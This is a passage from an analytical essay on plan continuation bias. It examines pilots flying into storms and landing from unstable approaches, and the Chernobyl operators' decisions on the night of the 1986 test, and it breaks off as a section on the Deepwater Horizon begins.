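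A later comparison supports the idea that the situation matters more than the kind of pilot. *Aircraft Encounters with Thunderstorms in Enroute vs. Terminal Airspace Above Memphis, Tennessee* (Rhoda, Kocab and Pawlak, 2002) compared aircraft passing high over Memphis with aircraft landing there in the same storms, on six days in 1999. The 1,187 overflights entered level 2 rain only six times and never anything heavier, whereas arriving aircraft flew through rain of level 2 or more hundreds of times. A pilot at cruising height can often avoid a storm by turning ten or twenty degrees or by flying over it. A pilot about to land who turns away may have to go to the back of the queue and meet more storms on the next attempt, and in extreme cases may have fuel for only one attempt.

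### Following another aircraft, running late, and flying after dark

Rhoda and Pawlak also tested whether things other than the weather affected pilots' choices. They called an aircraft a follower if another had flown the same route in the previous ten minutes, and a leader if none had. In heavy weather, leaders flew through 26% of the time and followers 56%. Within 25 km of the airport, 43% of leaders (22 of 51) and more than 90% of followers flew through.

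When the aircraft ahead gets through a storm safely, that is only weak evidence that the storm is safe. If a storm would bring down one aircraft in a hundred, the aircraft ahead would still get through 99 times in 100, so its safe passage lowers the odds that the storm is this dangerous by only 1%. A safe passage is better evidence of how rough the ride will be. Rhoda and Pawlak also warn that windshear can build up in the few minutes between one aircraft and the next.

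Followers may also have had other reasons for going on, because a steady stream of traffic tends to form where a route is passable. But Rhoda and colleagues' summary of their earlier work suggests that pilots take their lead from one another. They write that nearly all pilots stay on course, even when strong storms move into the approach path, until one turns away. If each crew relies on the crew in front, a whole line of aircraft may be following one crew's judgment about the weather.

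The finding about lateness best fits the usual account of press-on-itis, but it is the weakest. Rhoda and Pawlak report that late aircraft flew through heavy weather in 39 of 77 encounters (51%), and other aircraft in 79 of 531 (15%). These counts can't be right. They cover 608 of the 908 encounters with heavy weather and 118 of the 423 cases in which a pilot flew through, which would leave 300 encounters in which pilots flew through 305 times.

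The smaller comparison for aircraft more than 25 km out doesn't have this problem. Late aircraft flew through in 14 of 36 encounters (39%) and the others in 31 of 175 (18%). But "late" in this study means in the air at least 15 minutes longer than scheduled. American Flight 1420, which took off for Little Rock more than two hours behind schedule, would not have counted as late because of that delay alone. Detours around storms add time in the air, which uses fuel, so the pilots of late aircraft may have had fewer alternatives as well as more impatience.

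Pilots avoided storms about half as often at night as by day, although Rhoda and Pawlak had thought they might avoid more at night because lightning is easier to see then. Among storms with frequent lightning, pilots turned away from 60% by day and 31% by night, though there were only 42 such encounters at night. Perhaps pilots rely on seeing the shape of a storm cloud, or can't tell in the dark which cloud the flashes come from. If either is true, they went on because they had fewer cues, not because they ignored the ones they had. The night storms may also have differed from the day storms in ways that the radars missed.

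Airlines also did not differ detectably in how often their pilots flew through storms. Pilots who had to make several turns on the way in, which adds to their work and can spoil the radar picture, flew through heavy weather no more often than pilots who came straight in (85% against 88%). Only 16 encounters involved a straight approach, so this is weak evidence against the idea that a heavy workload makes crews more likely to continue.

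In *Prediction of Terminal-area Weather Penetration based on Operational Factors*, Lin and Balakrishnan (2013) trained a statistical model to predict which arriving flights would go through severe weather. They used data from eight stormy days at Chicago O'Hare in 2008 and measured how much each piece of information helped the prediction. The amount of bad weather within 50 km of the airport helped most. The number of aircraft that had recently flown the same path helped somewhat, which fits the Dallas result, and measures of delay helped less. A measure that helps a model to predict isn't necessarily a cause, but the O'Hare data give little support to the idea that pilots fly into storms because they are behind schedule. Lin and Balakrishnan also noted that when a storm was directly over the airport, flights could land only by going through it.

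Flying through severe weather was much rarer in these data. On average, about 67 of roughly 4,450 flights in the test samples did so, or 1.5%. The definition of severe weather was strict, and the 1.5% is a share of all arriving flights, whereas the Dallas two thirds is a share of encounters. A figure for how often pilots fly into storms is hard to interpret without knowing which of these it is.

### Unstable approaches and the crews who land from them

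Most airlines have a rule for when to abandon an unstable approach, whereas no rule tells a pilot exactly when to turn away from a storm. The crew must go around if the aircraft is outside the limits at a set height, usually 1,000 or 500 feet, or goes outside them below that height.

Crews rarely break off an unstable approach. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews go around on about 3% of those. At those rates, a million approaches would include 40,000 unstable ones, of which 38,800 would end in a landing. The full report, Blajev and Curtis's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017), gives a similar range.

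Some of the support for these figures comes from airlines and agencies that spoke off the record, so the figures are worth checking against other data. Blajev and Curtis also describe almost 500,000 flights in which crews went around on 0.29% of approaches, for any reason. If 4% of those approaches were unstable, crews would have broken off only about 7% of the unstable ones, even if every go-around had followed an unstable approach. Crews also go around for other reasons, such as an aircraft still on the runway, so the true share must be lower, and 3% is plausible.

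The count also depends on how "unstable" is defined. Most airlines' rules require a go-around if the aircraft breaks any one of the limits, but many monitoring programmes flag an approach only if it breaks more than one. The mildest cases are therefore not counted, and crews presumably break off even fewer of those. A couple of airlines told the Foundation that their crews obey the rule nearly 100% of the time, though nobody outside those airlines seems to have checked. If they are right, whether crews land from an unstable approach depends heavily on what their company expects of them.

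To find out why crews press on, the Foundation hired the Presage Group, a consultancy for which Curtis works. Presage surveyed 2,340 pilots online and asked each to recall in detail the last time they had either landed from an unstable approach or gone around. In the previous five years, 27% of the pilots had only gone around and 21% had only landed from an unstable approach. The rest had done both, and Presage randomly assigned them to recall one or the other.

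Random assignment was a good idea, because cautious pilots who always go around may differ in many ways from bold ones who always land, and comparing them would confuse those differences with the effects of the event. But the two random groups were very unequal, with 16% of the sample recalling a go-around and 36% a landing. Either Presage deliberately assigned more pilots to recall a landing, or many of those it asked to recall a go-around dropped out. If they dropped out, the groups may no longer be comparable.

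The table shows some of the results for these two groups. Scores are averages on a six-point scale, where higher means more of the quality named.

| Pilots' answers | Recalled a go-around | Recalled a landing |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Gut feeling for threats | 4.30 | 3.29 |
| Able to anticipate a go-around | 4.11 | 3.29 |
| Confident of flying a go-around well | 5.29 | 5.34 |
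| Tired | 2.75 | 2.92 |
| Agreed with the company's policy | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Made the right decision | 5.74 | 3.51 |

The pilots' assessments of the situation differed most on how dangerous the approach was, and those who landed had thought it manageable. They reported being no more tired than the pilots who went around, and no less confident in their ability to go around. Only 46% said that the crew had discussed going around. Blajev and Curtis add that 56% of the pilots who went around remembered someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed.

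Pilots also rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how strongly various pressures had affected their decision. Those who landed reported slightly more pressure from colleagues (1.81 against 1.55) and from schedules and connecting passengers (1.60 against 1.43). Neither group thought the pressure was strong. People often don't notice such influences or don't like to admit them, so the true effect could be larger.

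Blajev and Curtis conclude that low awareness leads pilots to underestimate risk and therefore continue. Presage's model identified which kind of event a pilot was describing with 85% accuracy, using only the psychological answers. But the pilots were recalling events from an average of about three years earlier, and they already knew what they had decided. A pilot who went around has a reason to remember sensing danger, because otherwise the decision would look pointless. The model may be detecting how pilots explain their choices afterwards.

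The pilots who landed may also have been partly right, because those who went around had faced worse conditions. Windshear was present in 20% of the go-arounds and 13% of the landings. The runway was wet, icy or otherwise contaminated in 12% of go-arounds and 6% of landings, the crew couldn't see well enough in 19% and 10%, and the aircraft had strayed from its proper path in 70% and 49%. Some of the difference in perceived danger was therefore a difference in real danger, and a pilot who went around in the worse cases and landed in the better ones was using judgment. Blajev and Curtis acknowledge that the survey did not sort the approaches by their actual risk.

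The pilots who landed did not defend their decision very strongly, though. On the same six-point scale, they gave 4.15 to the statement that they should not have made the decision they did. Many had doubts even though most of their landings had gone normally, with few reports of a hard touchdown or loss of control. They may have regretted breaking a rule, and they may also have felt that regret was the proper response in a survey about safety.

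In a separate exercise, Presage gave pilots an imaginary flight, varied the wind, runway length and braking conditions at random, and asked how far outside the limits they would have to be before going around, using their own judgment and disregarding company rules. Poor braking conditions made them noticeably more cautious. They generally thought an aircraft should be on the correct path by about 800 feet, but that they could correct its speed or descent rate until about 500 feet. Pilots who think this way will often continue past a 1,000-foot limit without feeling they are taking a risk.

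Blajev and Curtis say that pilots who land from unstable approaches consider their company's criteria unrealistic. That fits poorly with the scores for agreement with company policy, which were nearly the same in the two random groups and above the middle of the scale in both. Pilots may accept the policy in general and still think it doesn't apply to the approach they are flying.

The pilots' managers mostly didn't know how rarely crews obeyed the go-around rule. Presage also surveyed managers responsible for the policies or for day-to-day flight standards. Industry data suggest that crews obey the rule less than 10% of the time, but only 14 of the 128 managers whose answers Presage used gave a figure that low for their own crews. Few managers answered the survey, and those who did were probably more interested in the problem than most. A pilot who lands from an unstable approach is therefore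 unlikely to hear about it.

Ross and Tomko (2021), in *Go-Around Noncompliance During Unstabilized Approaches and Landings in Commercial Aviation*, took a random sample of 95 reports of unstable approaches from 2012 to 2016 that American crews had filed with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. They tested whether nine human factors recorded in the reports, including fatigue, time pressure and workload, predicted which crews had landed. None was a statistically significant predictor. Loss of situational awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what the aircraft and its surroundings were doing, came closest. It was associated with nearly three times the odds of landing, but the uncertainty ranged from no effect to about nine times the odds.

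With 95 reports, only a fairly large effect would have stood out, so this neither refutes nor confirms Blajev and Curtis. The sample is also unusual in that crews had gone around in almost 37% of cases, about twelve times the rate in the flight data, probably because crews are much more likely to file a report after going around.

### How many accidents would going around prevent?

Blajev and Curtis argue that no other single decision could reduce accidents as much as the decision to go around, which they say could prevent 54% of all accidents. They start from a study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the side or end of the runway, and report that a go-around could have avoided 83% of them. They get the 54% by applying that 83% to the share of all accidents that happen during approach and landing, which is about 65%.

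But the 83% applies to runway excursions, while the 65% covers all approach-and-landing accidents, including those in which aircraft hit the ground short of the runway. Blajev and Curtis report that excursions make up 33% of all accidents, and 83% of 33% is about 27%, which is half the headline figure but still a lot of accidents.

Elsewhere in the report they write that going around could have prevented more than 80% of approach-and-landing accidents, which would justify the multiplication. Ross and Tomko repeat the 83% as a figure for approach-and-landing accidents. Either two analyses happened to give nearly the same answer, or someone applied the excursion figure to all landing accidents. Until someone shows that the two figures are separate findings, 27% is the safer number.

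Both estimates are also optimistic. They count the accidents that a go-around might have prevented without subtracting those that extra go-arounds would cause. And 52% of the landing excursions followed a stable approach that went wrong only in the last moments, so obeying the rule at 500 feet would not have prevented them. The crews would have had to abandon the landing at or near the runway.

The claim that press-on-itis was present in 42% of cases (about 32) comes from an older Foundation study of 76 accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997. The crew had started a go-around in 17% of the 76, compared with 3% of ordinary unstable approaches. Crews tend to go around when things are already bad, and some of these crews probably did so too late to help, so the higher rate doesn't show that going around is dangerous.

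### The risk of going around, and what rate would be right

Airline pilots seldom fly a go-around. A short-haul pilot may do one or two a year, and a long-haul pilot one every two or three years. Often with no warning, they must add a lot of power close to the ground, raise the nose, retract the flaps and wheels in the right order and fit back into traffic. They can lose control or come too close to another aircraft.

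Blajev and Curtis state that one in ten go-around reports records a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Such an outcome is still much less serious than an accident. The executive summary gives the figure as one in ten go-arounds, but the share among all go-arounds is probably lower, because crews have more reason to report one that went badly. In the data from almost 500,000 flights, crews exceeded the maximum speed for the flaps in 2.4% of go-arounds by single-aisle jets and 3.4% by larger ones. These figures cover only one kind of hazard, but they include every go-around in the data, whether or not the crew reported it.

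The risk of a go-around depends partly on when the crew decides to make it. The Foundation's reviewers looked at 64 published investigations involving go-arounds and judged 18 of the go-arounds to be high-risk. The crew had delayed the decision in 39% of the high-risk go-arounds, compared with 8% of the moderate-risk ones. The situation was already complicated at the start of half of the high-risk go-arounds, compared with 8% of the moderate-risk ones. The reviewers did not choose the 64 cases at random, so these percentages may not hold generally, but the percentages suggest that some of the danger blamed on going around comes from having pressed on first.

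If crews always obeyed the rule, go-arounds would rise about fourteenfold, from 0.29% of approaches to a little over 4%. Almost all the landings replaced by the extra go-arounds would have been safe, so it isn't obvious that crews should obey the rule every time. Blajev and Curtis say that crews should go around only when the approach is riskier than the go-around.

The stopping rule can help here, and an example with invented numbers shows what that depends on. Suppose there are 100,000 unstable approaches of three kinds. The extra risk of landing is the chance of an accident if the crew lands minus the chance if it goes around.

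| Approach | Number | Extra risk of landing | Extra accidents if all land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly outside the limits | 80,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.08 |
| Well outside | 15,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.30 |
| Far outside | 5,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 2.50 |

If an average accident is 20,000 times as bad as the time and fuel a go-around uses, crews should go around whenever the extra risk is above 1 in 20,000. That covers only the approaches far outside the limits, which are 5% of the total. If an accident is 200,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 200,000 and the right go-around rate is 20%. Going around every time is right only if an accident is more than a million times as bad. That might be true of a crash that kills everyone on board, but running off a runway usually does much less harm.

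If the right go-around rate is 5%, the actual 3% looks nearly acceptable. But it also matters which approaches crews break off. If all 3,000 go-arounds came from the worst group, they would prevent 1.5 of the 2.88 extra accidents, or about half. If crews broke off 3% of each group, they would prevent less than 0.1. The survey suggests that the actual pattern is between these two cases, because windshear and contaminated runways were more common when crews went around but were also present in many landings.

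The Burbank crew landed from an approach that was about as far outside the limits as an approach can be. If crews can't reliably recognise the worst cases, they have to go around more than 5% of the time to catch them, because some of their go-arounds will be unnecessary. The right rate is therefore probably several times the present 3% but well short of 100%, unless pilots are so bad at telling the cases apart that a rule without exceptions would work better.

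### Misjudging the danger, or counting what is already spent

Pilots might continue because they think the danger is small, or because they have come too far to want to stop. The difference matters because better information would help only with the first. It is hard to separate these reasons using data from ordinary flights, because the pilots who have come the furthest are also the busiest.

Most research on pilots pressing on has looked at small aircraft. A pilot who navigates by looking out of the window and flies on into cloud may lose sight of the ground and then lose control of the aircraft. *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking*, which covers helicopters and small aeroplanes, includes seven quantitative studies. Six are mainly about pilots who navigate by sight continuing into worsening weather, and the seventh includes this among its scenarios.

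A simulator suits the question because every pilot can meet the same weather. Suppose that volunteers set out on a two-hour flight, and half of them meet low cloud after 30 minutes and half after 90. If the sunk cost effect is at work, those who meet it late should press on more. But pilots who reason well should also press on more at that point, because they have only half an hour left to fly and a long way back. More pressing on late in the flight would therefore be weak evidence of a sunk cost effect.

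It would be more informative to find that pilots press on at least as much when cloud comes early in the flight as when it comes late, because that would count against sunk cost as the main explanation. A stricter test would change only how far the pilot had already flown, keeping the distances to the destination and to the nearest alternative airport the same.

Misjudgment is easier to test because the experimenter sets the visibility. Researchers can ask pilots to estimate it and see whether those who go on overestimate it. If pilots estimate it accurately and go on anyway, the problem is in their decision. A framing experiment can test Orasanu and Martin's suggestion that pilots gamble when turning back feels like a loss. Given the same facts, half the pilots would read that diverting guarantees a safe landing and half that it guarantees a ruined trip. Any difference in how often they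 divert would come from the wording.

In all these simulator experiments, nobody can die and the dinner at the destination isn't real. Both *C* and *L* are therefore smaller than on a real flight, and there is no reason to expect them to shrink by the same proportion. Volunteers who know that researchers are watching may also fly more carefully than they would alone. For these reasons, the experiments are better at showing what makes pilots more or less likely to continue than how often they do.

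The evidence from airline flights leans towards misjudgment as the reason pilots press on. Pilots who landed from unstable approaches had rated the danger much lower than those who went around, and the pressures they reported were weak. At Dallas, pilots avoided fewer storms in the dark, when they could see less of them. Sunk cost doesn't easily explain why one crew lands and another goes around, since every crew on final approach has already flown almost the whole trip. It could still help explain why so few crews stop. The late arrivals at Dallas are consistent with sunk cost, but equally consistent with a shortage of fuel.

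## The reactor test at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986

Shortly after one in the morning on 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine began an electrical test with the reactor at less than a third of the power the test programme called for. The reactor exploded within a minute. Pilots who continue a bad approach have learned how dangerous it can be, but these operators were badly mistaken about what their reactor could do, so whether they showed plan continuation bias depends largely on what they knew.

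The main source is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, by the nuclear safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It corrects INSAG-1, which the same group wrote in 1986 after hearing the Soviet Union's account. The IAEA published INSAG-7 together with a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg, which had examined the plant's records and rules. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, drew up the test programme and was in the control room that night. He spent almost four years in prison and answered his critics in the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International* in 1991 and 1995.

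### What the test was for

Nuclear fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops, so the pumps that cool it must keep running. The worst accident the designers planned for was a large pipe breaking just as the plant lost outside electricity. Diesel generators would take over, but they needed time to start. The designers meant to fill part of that gap with the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after the operators cut off its steam. As it slowed, which engineers call the rundown, it could drive some of the pumps.

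Unit 4 went into service in December 1983 without a rundown test, which the Soviet commission thought should have come first. Engineers had tried one at Unit 3 in 1982, but the generator could not supply suitable current for long enough, so they decided to improve the system that regulated its output. They tried again with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. Dyatlov says only that the earlier results were unsatisfactory.

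The fourth attempt was scheduled for the end of a planned maintenance shutdown. There had been one attempt a year since 1984, so the next chance would probably have come at the next long shutdown, perhaps a year later. Stopping would therefore mostly have meant another year without a proven rundown, at a plant that had already run for more than two years without one. Very little electricity would have been lost, because the reactor was about to shut down anyway.

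### Steam, xenon and the control rods

Reactivity describes whether a chain reaction is growing or dying away. When it is positive, power rises. Operators hold it near zero with control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going.

Water flowed through the reactor's core and partly boiled there. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so more steam meant more reactivity. In many other designs, the water also slows the neutrons so that they split uranium efficiently, and losing water therefore weakens the reaction. At Chernobyl, graphite blocks slowed the neutrons instead. Hotter fuel reduced reactivity, and near full power this effect outweighed that of the steam. At low power, however, a small rise in power produced far more extra steam than it did near full power, so the steam's effect could be the larger one and the rise in power could cause a further rise.

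Xenon, a gas that forms in the fuel, absorbs neutrons strongly. At steady power, neutrons destroy it about as fast as it forms. When the operators reduce power, the neutrons immediately destroy less xenon, but it keeps forming for hours. It builds up, and the operators have to pull out control rods to keep the reactor going. They tracked this with the reactivity margin, which is roughly the number of rods' worth of absorption still in the core. The reactor had 211 rods. At steady full power, the rules specified a margin of 26 to 30. The operators needed the chief engineer's permission to run with less than 26, and at 15 they had to shut the reactor down immediately.

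The control rods had a design fault. Most had a length of graphite below the absorbing part, and when one of these rods was fully out, 1.25 metres of water lay below the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity there rose before it fell. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. According to calculations made after the accident, an emergency shutdown with a margin of about 30 rods cut reactivity strongly. With a margin of 15, it had only a weak effect for the first six seconds, and with 7 it raised reactivity for the first eight.

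### The night by the clock, and the chances to stop

The table gives the reactor's thermal power, or heat output, which was 3,200 megawatts (MW) at full power. The midnight figures come from Dyatlov and the rest from the Soviet commission.

| Time | Thermal power (MW) | Reactivity margin (rods) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 07:10 | 1,500 | 13.2, leaving out 12 automatic rods |
| 15:20 | about half of full power | 16.8 |
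| 23:10 | about half of full power | 26 |
| Midnight | 760 | 24 |
| 26 April, 00:28 | fell from about 500 to 30 | unknown |
| 01:03 | 200 | unknown |
| 01:22:30 | 200 | 8, calculated after the accident |

The first chance to stop came at 07:10 on 25 April, when the computer put the reactivity margin below the limit of 15 rods. The operators kept the reactor at half power until the afternoon. The computer had left out 12 automatic rods that were partly in the core, as recorded in the log, so Dyatlov argues in NEI that the true margin was at least 15. The commission called the continued operation a violation, probably a deliberate one, but found that it did not cause the accident. Stopping then would have meant losing the test and a day's electricity for the grid.

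At 14:00 the crew disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test programme required. The grid controller in Kiev then asked for a postponement because another power station was late to start. The reactor ran at half power for nine more hours with its emergency cooling disconnected. The IAEA's advisers thought this had no effect on the accident but showed a poor attitude to safety. When the controller let the shutdown resume at about 23:00, the crew could have dropped the test and lost nothing else. They had little reason to, though, because the margin had recovered to 26.

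At midnight a new shift took over. Power was slightly above the 700 MW that Dyatlov had written into the programme, and the plan was to hold it there while taking the electrical load off the turbine. Instead, although nothing had gone wrong yet, the shift kept reducing power, apparently after a disagreement between two foremen.

At 00:28, with power at about 500 MW, the operators switched from one automatic control system to another, and power collapsed to about 30 MW, or 1% of full power. One passage of the commission's report blames the engineer at the controls for reacting too slowly, and another says the cause is unknown. Dyatlov says such drops were not rare. The crew could see that the reactor had almost shut down, that its power was far below the level set in the test programme, and that xenon would make it hard to raise the power again. This was their best chance to stop, because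 they could have let the reactor finish shutting down and lost only the test.

They pulled out more rods instead, and by about 01:00 they had steadied the reactor at 200 MW. At 01:03 and 01:07 they switched on two extra cooling pumps, as the programme required. The power gauge showed they were 500 MW short. They had no figure for the margin, because the computer did not record the reactor's condition on tape until 01:22:30, and engineers at another plant calculated the figure of 8 after the accident.

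By then stopping may no longer have been safe. The usual way to shut the reactor down was to press the emergency button, which inserted the control rods. The commission thought that pressing it at any time from about 00:30 would have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. Dyatlov goes further and says that the reactor would have exploded if the crew had cancelled the test and pressed the button. Reinserting the rods slowly, a few at a time, might have been safer, but nobody in the control room had a reason to prefer it.

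At 01:23:04 the operators cut off steam to the turbine, and it began to run down. Four of the eight pumps slowed with it, and the flow of water through the core fell by 10 to 15% over the next 35 seconds. More of the water turned to steam, but the automatic controls kept power steady. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency button to lower the control rods, but they jammed halfway down. The instruments signalled a dangerous surge in power three seconds after the button was pressed, and a rupture in the reactor six seconds after that.

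The commission could not establish why the operator pressed the shutdown button. Dyatlov says the operator pressed it calmly, because the test was over and the briefing had told the crew to shut the reactor down. The IAEA's advisers were less sure that the shutdown alone caused the accident, and thought the slowing pumps had contributed. The recorded data fit Dyatlov's account well, because they show no rise in power before 01:23:40. If he is right, the 36 seconds of the test made little difference, and the decision that matters is the one made an hour earlier to bring the power back up.

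### What the 1986 report got wrong

In August 1986, Soviet experts told the IAEA that an extremely improbable combination of violations by the staff had caused the accident. They left out the fault in the control rods. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible and did not try to construct others, and INSAG-1 put most of the blame on the operators. The table shows what the advisers wrote in 1992 about the main charges.

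| Charge against the operators in 1986 | The IAEA's advisers in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 MW, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| Their error made the power collapse at 00:28 | There may have been no operator error as such |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | The procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
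| They broke the rules by disconnecting the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could allow it and had done so |
| They switched off the protection against low water level | Protection at a lower level stayed on throughout |
| They ran with too small a reactivity margin | True, and more dangerous than anyone had said in 1986, but they probably did not know the value |

In 1986 the blocked shutdown was one of the most damaging charges against the operators, because it suggested that they had disabled a safeguard that would have worked. By 1992 the advisers thought that this safeguard might only have made the explosion happen about half a minute earlier, and they put most weight on the reactor's physical characteristics and the design of its control rods.

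However, they still thought that the operators' critical actions had been "most ill judged". They used their harshest word, "reprehensible", for both the designers' failure to correct a fault they had known about for years and the crew's decision to change the test on the spot when they knew the reactor was in a very different condition from the one intended.

Dyatlov thought this second verdict little better than the first. In his 1995 NEI article he accuses the advisers of keeping to their original position because they had already committed themselves to it, which is close to a charge of escalation of commitment. The table above doesn't support this very well, since the advisers dropped most of their specific charges. He has a better case when he says that they blamed people for not making up for design errors those people had never been told about.

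### The case that the crew pressed on

According to the IAEA's advisers, when the crew could not restore the power to 700 MW, they "did not stop and think" but altered the test to suit the conditions they had. The advisers say that when a test at a nuclear plant cannot go as planned, the staff should halt it until someone has properly evaluated the changes. Nobody halted the test for such an evaluation between 00:28 and 01:23.

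The Soviet commission blamed a long-standing habit of reaching a set goal at all costs, and a system of bonuses and penalties that favoured producing electricity over safety. The habit may well have mattered, but the commission offered no evidence of it from that night. The bonuses explain less, because the test produced no electricity and the reactor was closing for maintenance.

Dyatlov replies that 700 MW was never a safety condition. He says that when he drew up the programme, he expected the crew to check the main safety valves first. That check required a lot of heat from the reactor because each valve could release 725 tonnes of steam an hour. The rundown test needed far less, and after the power collapsed he settled for 200 MW because it was enough and the rules allowed it.

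This answers part of the charge well. If he is telling the truth, the man who wrote the figure knew why it was there and had a reason to think it no longer applied. A crew that drops a requirement after its purpose has gone is not ignoring a warning. But he had been to prison over the decision, and his account doesn't cover how the reactor reached 200 MW. It got there after a collapse in power, with xenon building up, which was different from reducing power to that level in an orderly shutdown.

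He also insists that he chose 200 MW and was not forced to accept it, since in a reactor where rising power increases reactivity, nothing prevents the operators from raising it further. That may show that a higher power was possible, but it can't have been his reasoning at the time, because his 1991 article says that the operators had no way of knowing that the reactor behaved like this at low power. The disagreement matters less than it seems because, whether the crew could not reach 700 MW or chose not to, they changed the power and still aimed to finish the test that night.

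### The case that nobody had told them

In other respects the crew lacked the information they needed. The rules did not prohibit running the reactor at 200 MW. After some automatic power reductions, the procedures told operators to take it to between 200 and 300 MW and set no limit on how long it could stay there. The crew could reasonably assume that the designers had checked that this was safe, but the designers had made no calculations for power levels below half of full power.

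The rules on raising the power again after 00:28 were ambiguous. After a short shutdown from less than half power, the operators could restart only if the margin had been at least 30 beforehand, and Dyatlov puts it at 24 at midnight. After a partial reduction, a margin of 15 was enough. A shutdown meant that power had fallen to zero, but the procedures didn't specify whether this was neutron or thermal power. Neutron power, which instruments measure by counting neutrons, read zero for about five minutes, while thermal power stayed at about 30 MW or a little above. The commission concluded that the crew broke the rules if the procedures meant neutron power but not if they meant thermal power. Dyatlov calls the distinction irrelevant because the unit could directly measure only neutron power, but neutron power was the reading that fell to zero.

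The margin was hard to check. The computer that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to process its measurements, according to the IAEA's advisers. Dyatlov says it took about five minutes, but that the result was useless while conditions were changing. The computer also became unreliable during the test period. An operator could instead read the depth of each rod from the instruments, correct the readings and add them up, but at low power he might already be making up to 1,000 adjustments an hour. No alarm sounded when the margin fell too low.

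The crew believed that the margin mattered because they needed enough rods in the core to keep the power even across it. Nobody had explained that with too few rods in, pressing the emergency button would at first increase the power, so even a correct figure for the margin would not have warned them of this danger. Engineers had discovered this effect in late 1983, at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and during the start-up of Chernobyl Unit 4. In 1984 the chief designer's organisation told every plant with this type of reactor that it intended to limit the number of rods that operators could withdraw completely. It never imposed the limit, and the operating procedures stayed the same.

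A cue is useful only to someone who knows what it means, so the likelihood ratio described in the first section depends on what the observer knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two engineers each think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reactor is about to explode, and both then learn that the margin is 8. One knows about the rods and judges this reading 500 times as likely in a reactor about to explode as in a safe one, so his estimate rises to about one in three. The other believes that the emergency button works whatever the margin is, so the reading hardly changes his estimate. He isn't reasoning badly, and being more willing to stop wouldn't make up for what he doesn't know.

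Dyatlov writes in NEI that after earlier emergency shutdowns, operators had occasionally seen signals that power was too high or rising too fast. The signals made no sense just after the rods had gone in, so the operators took them for false alarms. He came to think that the rods had caused real surges. According to a report quoted by the Soviet commission, the ministry running the plants had also paid too little attention to such signals. They were probably the best cues anyone had, and they came before the test, in some cases by years, when there was no plan to abandon and plenty of time to investigate.

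The missing knowledge also made continuing seem less risky. The crew thought they could stop at any moment by pressing a button, but they had probably lost that option by about 00:30. A pilot who did not know his engines had failed would make the same mistake if he thought he could still go around.

### What the crew should have known anyway

The IAEA's advisers thought recognizing the danger should have been second nature to any responsible operator, even one who didn't know about the graphite. A fully withdrawn rod has to travel some way before it absorbs many neutrons, so a reactor with almost every rod out can't shut down quickly even if the rods are well designed. The Soviet commission noted, however, that operators of the other main Soviet type of reactor were allowed to withdraw their rods fully. The advisers' standard therefore seems stricter than the one Soviet operators had learned.

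Overlooking the limit of 15 is harder to excuse. Dyatlov admits in NEI that it was a mistake, but says the staff took the margin seriously because losing control of how power is spread through the core can cause a major accident. So they knew a low margin was dangerous, though they had the wrong danger in mind. They also had reason to suspect it was low, because it had been 24 at midnight and they had since pulled out more rods to overcome the xenon. The advisers thought the operator probably realised that the margin was shrinking.

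Dyatlov plays down the fall in the margin from 15 rods to 8, which he says leaves seven rods on the operators' conscience. By his figures, those seven rods added 0.14% to the 2.5 to 3% of reactivity that would already come from turning the cooling water to steam. That is a fair point about steam, but it leaves out how the missing rods affected the emergency shutdown. According to calculations made after the accident, a shutdown with a margin of 15 would have reduced reactivity weakly from the start, while with 7 it increased reactivity for eight seconds. Dyatlov is probably right that 15 was not safe either, but the seven missing rods could still have made the explosion much worse.

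Finding out the margin late would not have helped. If someone had worked out at 01:10 that it was 8, the rule would have required the operators to shut the reactor down immediately, and they would have pressed the same button. Checking the margin could have saved them only if they had done so before or during the attempt to raise the power, and had then stopped pulling rods out.

### How far it was plan continuation

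This was a plan continuation error as Orasanu and colleagues define it, and it also meets the stricter definition used here, because the reactor's condition after 00:28 called for a new plan. But we can infer little from this about whether the crew reasoned badly. Hindsight bias can easily mislead here, because no one had the figure of 8 rods until after the explosion.

The fairest way to judge the crew is by their choice at 00:28, using only what they knew then. The reactor's power had just fallen almost to zero, for reasons they may not have understood. Xenon was building up, and they did not know the value of the reactivity margin, though they knew it was important. They could not have estimated the probability of an explosion, but they knew enough to expect a serious accident if they lost control of the power. Since stopping would only have postponed the test, even a small chance of such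 an accident should have been enough to make them stop. Raising the power again to finish the test therefore looks like plan continuation bias, though a milder case than the landing at Burbank, where a written rule and a sounding alarm both meant the crew should stop.

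## The failed pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon in 2010

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had a test for the danger they faced, whereas the operators at Chernobyl had no instrument that could have warned them what the emergency button would do. On 20 April 2010 the crew ran the test and saw pressure that meant the well was leaking, but after a long discussion they decided that the well had passed. Less than two hours later, oil and gas reached the rig, and the explosions killed 11 people.

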